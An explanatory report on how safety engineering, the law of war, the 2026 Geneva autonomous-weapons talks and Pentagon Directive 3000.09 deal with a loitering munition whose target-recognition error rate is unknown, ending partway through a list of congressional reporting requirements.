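The default also applies when nobody specified the tasks. According to the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide to carrying out the software work, a programme will probably miss its safety requirements if the contract does not define the developer's safety tasks. The guide also allows the buyer and the developer to agree on a modified task list, so an official who hears that every task is complete should ask to see the list.

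The default-to-High rule is the closest thing in the standard to a rule for unknown risk, but unfinished work triggers it, and a missing probability does not. A developer who completes every task escapes the default even if nobody can say how often the munition will attack civilian trucks. The engineers then use the results to reassess the risk. An optional appendix advises them to treat insufficient evidence as risk and suggests counting the barriers between a software defect and a death:

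- High if no independent interlock remains, or if the defect can lead directly to a death.
- Serious if one interlock or human action remains.
- Medium if two remain.
- Low if three remain.

This is a sensible way to proceed without a probability, and the munition beyond radio range would again be rated High. The barriers must be independent, so engineers should not count a second recognition program trained on the same photographs as another barrier.

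The list of tasks is also poorly suited to recognition software. Analysing a neural network's code shows how the program performs its calculations, but how it classifies trucks depends on millions of numbers learned from pictures. A developer could complete the code analysis properly and still know little about which trucks the munition will attack. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the Army's aviation and missile safety office, Mutuel judges that current safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI. The office has begun revising its software safety regulation, including how it determines the level of rigour.

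### When the weapon works as designed

Suppose the developer programs the munition to attack anything that its software scores above 0.9 as a launcher. The software scores a cement truck at 0.93, and the munition attacks it. Every part worked and the software met its specification, so a safety standard written around mishaps may not cover this case.

The definitions suggest that the attack that killed the driver was a mishap, meaning an event that results in unintentional death, injury or damage. The commander meant to destroy a launcher, so the driver's death was unintentional, and the definition does not require a part to fail. Engineers must also consider harm to the public when they identify hazards. The wording fits less well when a commander expects an attack on a real launcher to kill someone nearby and goes ahead. That death is foreseen, and safety engineers could reasonably leave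 it to the people who plan and review attacks.

The methods fit misidentification less well than the definitions do. The software tasks mainly build confidence that a program "will perform as specified", which the munition did. Analyzing the requirements could show that 0.9 is a bad threshold, but only if someone thinks to question it. The appendix counts barriers starting from a defect in the software's design or implementation, and a developer may deny that a wrong score is a defect. Some institutional habits also fit misidentification poorly, since Mutuel describes the Army's safety certification as verifying that equipment is safe for soldiers.

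The 2023 change was meant to address civilian harm more fully. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists three additions: a definition of civilian harm, a mention of it in the foreword, and civilian-harm requirements among the examples of requirements that a programme should identify. None of the listed changes alters the severity categories, the matrix or the definition of a mishap.

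The change also had a narrower purpose than preventing misidentification. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort after launch, an adjustable explosive yield and a means of making a weapon safe. These features can limit the damage from a bad attack, but they do not help a seeker recognise a cement truck. The plan dealt with misidentified targets under a separate objective.

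DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, present the standard and Directive 3000.09 as parts of one effort to protect civilians. That is a fair account of the policy, but a programme can satisfy the new wording by adding requirements to a document without estimating how often its weapon selects the wrong target. It is safer to record misidentification as a separate hazard with Catastrophic severity, and to keep that hazard open even when engineers find no fault in the software.

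Mutuel proposes supplementing the standard with system-theoretic process analysis, a method that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. A command can be unsafe because the system fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. For the munition's attack function, analysts might list the following cases:

- It ignores a real launcher, which then fires.
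- It attacks a cement truck.
- It attacks a launcher just after a bus has pulled up beside it.
- It goes on searching after the launchers have left and only civilian traffic remains.

None of these requires a fault. The method produces design requirements and test cases but no probabilities, and Mutuel does not consider it a complete solution.

A new edition of the standard may address some of this. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group identified 62 gaps in the standard. Mutuel lists civilian harm and machine learning among the subjects for an edition F. The Air Force's May 1 safety supplement (2026) still cites edition E.

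### Why edition E dropped "residual risk"

Edition D of the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) had officials accept a system's "residual mishap risk". Edition E dropped the term. Rodriguez's briefing on the new definitions, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), gives two reasons. First, Pentagon policy since March 2007 had required officials to accept a risk before anyone was exposed to it, including during tests, but the old concept called for acceptance only once. Second, the term encouraged programmes to "close" hazards and stop looking for ways to reduce them.

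Edition E uses three terms instead. Initial risk is the first assessment, target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach, and event risk is the risk during a particular test, demonstration or fielding. Under *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012), an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. An official who accepts the munition's risk for trials on a desert range has not accepted it for a flight over a highway or for a new version of the recognition software.

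Outside the standard, people still use the term "residual risk", as Kapusta and colleagues did in 2025. It is still useful, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the work of reducing the risk is over.

### Arguing that the weapon is safe enough

Engineers using the matrix assign a risk level, whereas in a British safety case whoever is responsible for a system argues, with evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. They argue in part that they have reduced the risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. English courts have held since a coal-mining case in 1949 that people must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that the principle sorts risks into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable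 and broadly acceptable.

This test helps with some decisions about a weapon of unknown reliability. If the launchers are all on one side of a river, confining the munition to that side has almost no drawback, so the developer should do it whatever the error rate. The test is less useful for an expensive precaution. A second sensor that adds a third to the price may be well worth it if the munition mistakes one truck in 500 for a launcher, but is hard to justify if it mistakes one in 5 million. Placing a risk in the tolerable band also requires some idea of its size.

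The British test, ALARP, is still stricter on one point. The American standard has programmes reduce a risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", so a tight schedule is a reason to stop reducing the risk. Under ALARP, the developer would have to show that the delay was grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

Claims-based assurance also relies on structured argument. In the framework of Kapusta and colleagues, the developer breaks the main claim, that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk, into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. If one of the smaller claims is that the munition does not attack cement trucks, and nobody has tested it on cement trucks, a reviewer can see that the claim has no evidence. In a matrix, a rating of "Remote" could hide the same gap. The framework also covers whether people understand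 the risks well enough, so ignorance counts as a problem in itself.

A single argument covering the whole system can also make gaps between specialists easier to notice. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that approves a robot's mechanical parts while security testers look for familiar software weaknesses. Neither group checks whether someone could make the robot move unsafely by fooling its sensors.

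But the framework does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify who must judge the argument. Developers set the criteria and the review process themselves, with guidance from their organisations. A programme could thoroughly prove a modest claim about a weapon that might still be too dangerous to use. The process therefore depends heavily on having a reviewer who can reject the case.

### Lists of questions

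For *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021), Stumborg, Roh and Rosen of CNA, the US Navy's research centre, searched almost 200 documents, including some by campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, for concerns about autonomous systems. They found 4,641 entries, many of them duplicates, and reduced them to 565 "risk elements", each phrased as a question. These fall into 13 groups, or dimensions, such as the need for autonomy, the adequacy of testing, the presence of protected people, and the length and area of the mission.

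Most of the questions have yes-or-no answers. Developers can turn them into contract requirements, and commanders can use them as a checklist. Working through the list is a good way to find things that nobody considered. It also doesn't require a probability, since an officer doesn't need to know the munition's error rate to find out whether a test included busy roads.

The answers do not produce a risk level, however. Stumborg and colleagues chose not to rank the questions because their importance depends on the mission. They also rejected counting how often each concern appeared, since the ability to recognise an act of surrender came up in only two documents. One bad answer out of 565 could therefore be reason enough not to use a weapon, but the list would not show which questions are that important. The researchers also removed concerns that could not be measured, tested or otherwise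 acted on. That makes sense for writing contracts, but it could exclude some of the hardest cases, such as a decoy the enemy has not yet invented.

### Raising the risk when knowledge is weak

Blanchard and colleagues propose a risk-based system for regulating autonomous weapons internationally, adapted from the UN climate panel's framework. They assess a weapon's risk from four factors: the hazard, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what measures exist to respond. For the munition, these might be its error rate and warhead, the traffic on the road, the drivers' chances of shelter or medical help, and the abort link. Exposure and vulnerability depend on where the munition is used, so its risk can differ from place to place.

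When a weapon's reliability is unknown, it is useful to add a rating for background knowledge, which Blanchard and colleagues take from the risk researcher Terje Aven. Assessors judge whether the knowledge behind a probability is strong, medium or weak, based on the data, the assumptions, the understanding of the system and the agreement among experts. Weak knowledge can raise the risk level. In the paper's example, a chance of wrong targeting below 20% with weak support could be treated the same as a chance of 20% to 40% with strong support, which moves the weapon from low risk to high if the harm would be major.

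The numbers in the matrix are illustrative and would need changing. They would class a weapon with a well-supported 15% chance of major harm as low risk. Under the American standard's example figures, a 15% chance of killing someone is Frequent, and the risk is High. Because the matrix's bottom band is 20% wide, it would rate most weapons that anyone might seriously consider fielding as equally unlikely to go wrong.

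Blanchard and colleagues also want regulators to compare the risk with what the international community will tolerate. They suggest a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ)

Here I is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the protection of civilians, and C is how important the competing military interest is in the case at hand. Wₓ and Wᵧ are the general weights of the principle and the interest. A higher result favours protecting the principle. With equal general weights, an interference of 4 and a military importance of 2 give a result of 2. If a government argues successfully that the importance is 16, the result falls to 0.25. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign any values, because there is no agreement on acceptable levels and the numbers could look arbitrary. They would leave the decision to a forum of governments, armed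 forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, but acknowledge that the community it would represent is hard to define.

A military service could adopt the knowledge rating without waiting for that forum. The American standard permits a modified matrix if it derives from the original and is formally approved, so the service could add a rule that weak knowledge raises the probability by one level. Under that rule, a lethal hazard that engineers had rated Remote on judgement alone would move from Serious to High risk until testers had flown the munition in conditions like those of its intended use.

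## What the law of war requires when a weapon's behaviour is uncertain

The people who plan and launch an attack must judge whether it is lawful by the tests in the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, whether the engineers rated the risk High or Low. Most of the written tests are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, China and Russia, but the United States has not.

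### The treaty rules

| Article | What it requires | Does it bind states outside the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | A state must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Disputed |
| 50(1) and 52(3) | In case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian, and must presume that a normally civilian object has no military use | Unsettled |
| 51(4) | Attackers may not use a weapon that they cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires | Yes |
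| 51(5)(b) | Attackers may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | Yes |
| 57 | Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify targets, choose weapons that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Yes |

States outside the treaty must still follow customary law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) maintains the best-known study of these rules, though the study is not itself law. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites customary versions of the bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks and of the duty to take precautions, but for weapon reviews it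 cites only the treaty. Although the US government disputed the study's methods in 2006, the Pentagon's own Law of War Manual also requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, weigh expected civilian deaths and take feasible precautions. The Pentagon also reviews the legality of new weapons as a matter of policy.

Reviewers judge a weapon in its normal or expected use and can approve it for only some circumstances. They might allow the loitering munition over open desert but forbid it over towns. The ICRC holds that reviewers need to understand a weapon well enough to anticipate its behaviour, and that they must review it again if a software change affects how it selects targets. The protocol does not specify how much test evidence is enough, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions from the same 300 clean passes.

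Article 51(4) gives no figure either. Courts have applied it to weapons whose inaccuracy was well understood. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, partly over rockets his forces fired at Zagreb in 1995. The judges found that rockets fired from so far away scattered too widely to hit specific targets. They could rely on data about the rockets' spread, but a court judging the munition might find that nobody had measured the equivalent.

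### Doubt about the target

In cases of doubt, Article 50(1) requires an attacker to presume that any person is a civilian. Article 52(3) applies a similar presumption only to objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses and schools. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at the US military academy at West Point, argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that means of transport fall outside the presumption for objects. On their reading, the protocol would require an attacker who is unsure about a truck and its driver to presume that the driver is a civilian, but not that the truck is a civilian object.

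Some parties to the treaty also read the rule narrowly. Britain applies it only in cases of "substantial doubt", and Norway's military manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Nasu and Watts consider it unsettled whether customary law contains such a presumption.

The United States changed its position in July 2023. Since 2015, its manual had stated that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status and warned that such a presumption would encourage enemies to hide among civilians. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise. The official announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes this as a legal duty. The American wording is broader than the treaty's in that it covers all objects, including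 trucks, and applies whether or not anyone is in doubt.

Nasu and Watts criticised the change for going further than the treaty's own members have. They also asked whether a headquarters could apply the presumption on behalf of individual soldiers. No soldier will look at the truck before an autonomous munition attacks it, so the commander has to apply the presumption at launch and settle the doubt about every object the munition might later select.

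How much doubt there is depends on the traffic as well as the software. Suppose, with invented figures, that the munition recognises every launcher and mistakes one truck in 500 for one. In a stretch of desert with one launcher and 5 trucks, about 99% of the objects that it identifies as launchers really are launchers:

1 ÷ (1 + 5/500) ≈ 0.99

On a highway with one launcher and 500 trucks, the share falls to half:

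1 ÷ (1 + 500/500) = 0.5

A soldier who thought a vehicle was as likely to be a cement truck as a launcher would be in doubt. The munition would still attack it, because its software scores each vehicle separately and does not account for how rare launchers are. If the error rate is unknown, nobody can calculate what share of the vehicles it attacks would be launchers, and the commander has a reason for doubt about every vehicle on the road.

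### Expected harm at an unknown error rate

Proportionality is harder still to apply, because it depends on the civilian harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause. A commander who has no idea of the weapon's error rate may have no basis for expecting any particular level of harm.

Two invented cases help test the possible answers. In the first, a commander wants to send a naval version of the munition against enemy warships in ocean far from any shipping lane. In the second, a launcher has driven into a city street lined with shops, and the commander wants to send the munition in after it. Diplomats have also used invented cases. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) contains scenarios written for the UN's disarmament research institute, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed four workshops on them for delegates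 to the 2026 talks.

The commander can put a ceiling on the expected harm without knowing anything about the software. The munition cannot kill civilians who are not there, and at worst it attacks them every time they are. So, for a munition with one warhead:

average civilian deaths ≤ chance that civilians are within reach × number it could kill

Suppose a fishing boat with a crew of eight has a 1 in 200 chance of entering the ocean area during the search. The ceiling on expected deaths is then 8 ÷ 200, or 0.04. In the city street, people are certain to be within reach, and if the warhead could kill 12 of them, the ceiling is 12. Testers also did not try the weapon in a city street, so their results cannot lower that figure. Knowing the surroundings can therefore make up for not knowing how the weapon will behave, but only where civilians are scarce.

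A commander can judge the attack without knowing how many civilians it would kill if the judgement would be the same for any number from zero to the ceiling. If the launcher is about to fire on a barracks where 500 soldiers are asleep, a commander might conclude that even 12 civilian deaths would not be excessive. If the launcher has broken down and a ground patrol will reach it by evening, a single death might be excessive. In most cases between these two, the commander would need the missing number.

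"Expected" in the law does not mean a mathematical average, either. An average of 0.04 deaths can represent a 1 in 200 chance of killing eight people, and the treaty does not specify whether a commander should count such an outcome in full, discount it or leave it out. The ICRC would include all reasonably foreseeable harm, including harm to the fishing boat if the commander knows that boats occasionally pass.

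Lawyers also disagree about what counts as one attack. The ICRC counts a separate attack each time a weapon selects and engages a target, and says the attack begins when a human activates the weapon. On that view, a strike on a delivery van is an attack with no military target and no military advantage to weigh against the driver's death. If the whole flight is one attack, the commander can weigh a small chance of hitting the van against the benefit of destroying the launcher. The ICRC allows some weighing of this kind when several strikes serve one limited operation, such as destroying an air-defence network radar by radar. Even then, it wants the user to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law.

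Taken literally, that would rule out every weapon, since any missile can go astray. Elsewhere, the ICRC asks only that users account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes and be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. The practical dispute is about what a reasonable person may do when the weapon's error rate cannot be estimated.

### Judging in good faith on the available information

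On one view, commanders comply with the law if they make an honest and reasonable judgement from what they know at the time, even if they know little. The classic precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the charge over this destruction, because the situation as it appeared to him could have justified it. The Pentagon's law of war manual takes a similar approach, with its standard of a "good faith exercise of military judgment based on information available at the time".

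Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers is not unlawful in itself, because a commander could use it where there are no civilians, such as a remote desert or the high seas. Whether a particular attack is lawful then depends on whether a reasonable commander would have launched it in the circumstances.

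There are good reasons for this view. Armed forces never have complete information about a weapon, least of all a new one, and a rule that demanded it would leave them unable to act even under enemy fire. The alternatives can also be worse. If the commander's only other option against the launcher in the street is a salvo of unguided artillery, the commander knows roughly how far the shells will scatter, but they may flatten the block. A munition with an unknown error rate and a small warhead could well be the more careful choice.

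The naval attack easily passes this test, provided someone has checked for other ships. The city attack is harder to defend if the commander has no evidence about how the munition behaves in a street. Rendulic was wrong about the Soviet troops, but he drew his conclusion from reports. Good faith can excuse a mistaken belief like his, but it is much less clear that it can excuse a commander who attacks without grounds for any belief about what the munition will do.

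Later judges have also asked for more than honesty. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal, in the case of Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. A commander who launches a weapon relying on a contractor's brochure, without reading the available test report, would have trouble meeting that standard.

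### Ignorance that a test could have cured

A stricter answer starts from Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and assess the likely civilian harm. The ICRC takes this to include seeking the information needed for a meaningful assessment. On this view, if a test could have revealed the weapon's error rate, not running it is itself a failure of precaution. Without such a rule, an armed force could gain more legal freedom by testing less.

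The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but someone else usually decided years earlier not to test the weapon. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances at the time, and an officer with 20 minutes to stop a launcher cannot organise 300 test flights past cement trucks. One response is to separate the state's duty from the officer's. The state should have tested the munition before adopting it, under Article 36 if it is a party to the treaty, and it can be at fault even when the officer did everything possible that night. Whether any individual is guilty of a crime is a separate question that depends on that person's knowledge and intent.

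How much force the argument has therefore depends on why the estimate is missing:

- If the estimate exists but did not reach the unit, asking for it takes a phone call, and failing to ask is hard to defend.
- If nobody ran a possible test, the argument is strong against the state and weaker against the officer.
- If testers measured the rate in other conditions, a careful commander can still keep the mission within those conditions.
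- If the rate depends on a trick that the enemy has not yet invented, no test could have revealed it, and the argument has little purchase.

An officer who has no time for tests can still take other precautions. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a human-operated drone could reach the street in time, and its operator could hold fire when a school bus appeared, the rules may require the commander to send that drone instead. The ICRC says that a self-destruct timer or sophisticated fuse does not satisfy this duty by itself, though such features matter when choosing between two autonomous weapons.

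In the naval case, the missing test scarcely matters, because how often the munition confuses trawlers with frigates is irrelevant if no trawlers are present. The useful precaution is therefore to look for trawlers, using patrol aircraft and the transponder signals that many ships broadcast. The legal basis is slightly different at sea, because most of the protocol's rules on attacks apply there only when the fighting may affect civilians on land. For other naval attacks, Article 57(4) calls for "all reasonable precautions", and much of the rest comes from customary naval law.

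In the city case, the argument correctly implies that the commander should ask for the data, look for a better weapon, and wait if possible. But if the commander has done all that, the launcher is still there, and the munition is still the only weapon within range, the commander has met the duty to take precautions and still doesn't know the error rate.

### A ban on weapons that nobody can predict

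The ICRC's position is that the commander may not launch in that situation. The law requires an attacker to direct each attack at a military objective and to limit its effects. With an autonomous weapon, a human can judge whether an attack meets these requirements only before activation, because afterwards the weapon selects targets by itself. A commander who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot make that judgement. In the ICRC's view, launching anyway is "tantamount to blind firing" and therefore indiscriminate, even if the munition happens to hit a launcher.

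This argument does not depend on a probability, so it applies even when nobody can estimate one. The ICRC gives the example of someone who activates a weapon "without knowing whether objects other than enemy military vehicles" could trigger it. In its view, that is an indiscriminate attack whatever the true error rate turns out to be. The commander in the city is in that position, because nobody tested the munition among shops and delivery vans. On these facts, it seems right to judge the attack by what the commander can foresee, and the launch should not go ahead.

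The case at sea is more contested. The only ships in the area are enemy warships, so the commander can foresee everything the munition might hit, and the attack itself need not be indiscriminate. But the ICRC also regards some weapons as indiscriminate by nature, and its test for them differs from Schmitt's. Schmitt considers a weapon lawful in itself if a commander could use it lawfully in some setting. The ICRC requires that the weapon be able to comply with the law in all of its normal or expected circumstances of use. A munition that its owners expect to use both at sea and over cities could pass Schmitt's test and fail the ICRC's.

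A weapon that keeps learning after launch would probably fail the ICRC's test outright, because its functioning could change in ways its user did not foresee. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion about complex swarms that rely on machine learning, whose behaviour people could describe only through probability distributions. The lack of a reliable distribution for such swarms is a better objection than the need for one. Gunners also use probability distributions to describe where their shells fall, and nobody concludes that all artillery is unlawful.

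The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, but people can sometimes predict a weapon's behaviour without being able to explain it. Suppose the munition has completed 29,956 clean passes in conditions just like those of the mission, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at 1 in 10,000. Its engineers can then predict its behaviour, at least in those conditions, even if they cannot say why its neural network recognises launchers. The ICRC can reply that without an explanation nobody knows which small change of light or paint would make the predictions fail, and testers' experience with image-recognition software supports that. Still, a commander choosing between this munition and one with a clear design but no test record would be right to prefer the first.

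The ban also sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". It clearly covers weapons about which people know almost nothing, but in many less extreme cases governments will disagree about how much knowledge is enough.

History supports the case for a ban more than the definitions do. In 1907 governments agreed rules for naval contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them and which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons. The rules banned unanchored mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control. Governments set this time limit without asking how often a drifting mine would hit a passenger ship.

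On land, states began by restricting mines. A 1980 protocol proved too weak, a stronger one followed in 1996, and a year later most states banned anti-personnel mines instead of restricting them. The ICRC concludes that it is better to prohibit a weapon before armies depend on it, as governments did with blinding lasers. The comparison is imperfect because a blinding laser is easy to define, whereas the makers of an "unpredictable" weapon will usually say that it is predictable.

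### What governments and campaigners want

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The treaty would limit the rest to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, in places without civilians. A missile launcher would therefore qualify as a target, but not if it were in a busy street where civilians were present.

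The ICRC excludes other objects because their status can change between launch and strike. A bus that carried troops in the morning may be taking children home in the afternoon, and the bus would look the same to the munition's sensors. People's status can change faster. A soldier raising both hands to surrender may look to a sensor much like one lifting a rifle.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants binding law, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In August, it counted more than 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of a draft then before a UN expert group (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

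According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions at the November conference in Geneva, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The American position is consistent with its manual, which leaves much to the commander's judgement, and with a Pentagon directive that allows autonomous weapons subject to testing and approval. Its weakness is that existing law uses words such as "expected" and "feasible", whose meaning is disputed when the error rate is unknown.

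China has called for a ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a working paper submitted to the UN talks in 2022, it listed five characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal enough, no human controls them at any point in the mission, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover hardly any weapons. It would not cover the loitering munition, which does not learn in flight, even if nobody could say how often it attacks trucks. China would regulate other autonomous weapons and keep them under human control.

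Other governments oppose any suggestion of new law. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group that references to control and human judgement in its text set no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The group spent three years drafting rules. A December 2025 version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects can be "adequately anticipated and controlled" by the people responsible for it.

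According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July 2026 draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons when people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. It would also require that the weapons be tested in realistic and varied conditions and that they select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but objected that it did not ban weapons that target people and no longer included the December version's clause limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

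The testing duty may matter more than the prohibition to a commander who lacks an error rate. The prohibition largely restates the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, so a government that already reads that ban narrowly could read the new text the same way. A duty to test in realistic conditions would make it much harder to claim ignorance of how the weapon behaves.

Support for negotiations was broad. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on October 29. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the CCW committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years.

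The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, however, so a few objections were enough to block a mandate for a treaty. JURIST attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, emphasizes Russia's role. The members settled on a weaker mandate early on Saturday, November 21, after an all-night session.

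Under that mandate, the expert group will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He called the result a significant step forward, but Stop Killer Robots called it watered down, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

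Governments will decide only after the drafting whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. If they choose a protocol, it will bind only the states that join it.

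## Who may approve a weapon whose risk is unknown

Until the Geneva drafting ends in 2028, each government decides for itself who may approve an autonomous weapon. In the United States, senior Pentagon officials would have to approve the loitering munition's development and fielding, and acquisition officials would separately have to accept its safety risks. Neither procedure has a special rule for a risk that nobody can estimate, but both allow officials to refuse such a risk.

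### The senior review

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Any one of the three can stop the weapon by withholding approval. A working group from across the Pentagon supports them. The operational test office belongs to that group but has no vote on the weapon.

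| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets people exercise appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force | The weapon, its doctrine and its training have demonstrated this |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish engagements within the limits its users intend, or else stop or ask an operator | Not listed separately |
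| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned way of using the weapon account for it | Not listed separately |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
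| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Before a weapon is fielded, officials must verify that tests "assess" its reliability, but the directive does not specify how reliable it must be. A thorough test series would meet this requirement even if it found that the munition attacked one in 25 cement trucks. The officials could still refuse approval, because they must also verify that the safety measures keep unintended engagements to acceptable levels.

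Each time a weapon is reprogrammed, the count of clean trials starts again from zero, so an official who relies on quick corrections should ask how much retesting will follow each one.

Formal development begins well after the first sketches, at a set point in a major programme or after the preliminary design review in a smaller one. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon develops and then fields. If the Pentagon buys a finished munition from a company, the fielding review may be the first time senior officials examine it, by which time changing the design is expensive. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even if it is still a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, but a weapon used on a combat mission should still need the review, even if the mission is called an experiment.

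An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change beyond what the earlier approval covered. A flight over a highway clearly needs a new decision if officials approved the munition "against missile launchers in open desert by day", but if they approved it "against ground vehicles", the programme can argue that the highway was already covered. The less officials know about the weapon, the more narrowly they should describe what they are approving.

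### Weapons that do not need the review

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets.
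- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as jammers.

The loitering munition fits none of these groups, because it searches for targets far from any base and nobody supervises it. An automatic gun that shoots down drones attacking a base, with an operator ready to stop it, would usually fit the second. But that exemption covers only weapons meant to intercept attacks, not base defence in general, so it may not extend to shooting down a drone that is only photographing the runway.

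The exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, not on how much anyone knows about it. An exempt weapon with no reliable test record could therefore be more dangerous than a well-tested weapon that must go through review. Exempting a supervised gun beside a runway makes some sense, because it covers a small area and incoming rockets leave little time for alternatives. But the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were also defensive weapons with crews.

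Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, a legal review and approval through the ordinary acquisition system. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that Pentagon guidance requires programmes to document why a weapon is exempt. Combatant commanders need the senior approvals before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. If a commander moved the runway gun to a convoy of trucks and let it fire at vehicles on the road, the exemption would no longer apply.

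### The waiver for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the officials who would otherwise have to judge the evidence in that review (the under secretaries involved and the vice chairman) may request the waiver.

The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts, or specify what evidence should replace the review. But a waiver removes only the requirements for senior approval. Testing and legal review are still required and the law of war still applies, so a waiver does not allow a programme to deploy an untested munition.

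Congress has required the Pentagon to disclose more about these decisions. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence policy act, describe three requirements from successive years:

- Since the 2024 act, the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.
- The 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received waivers.
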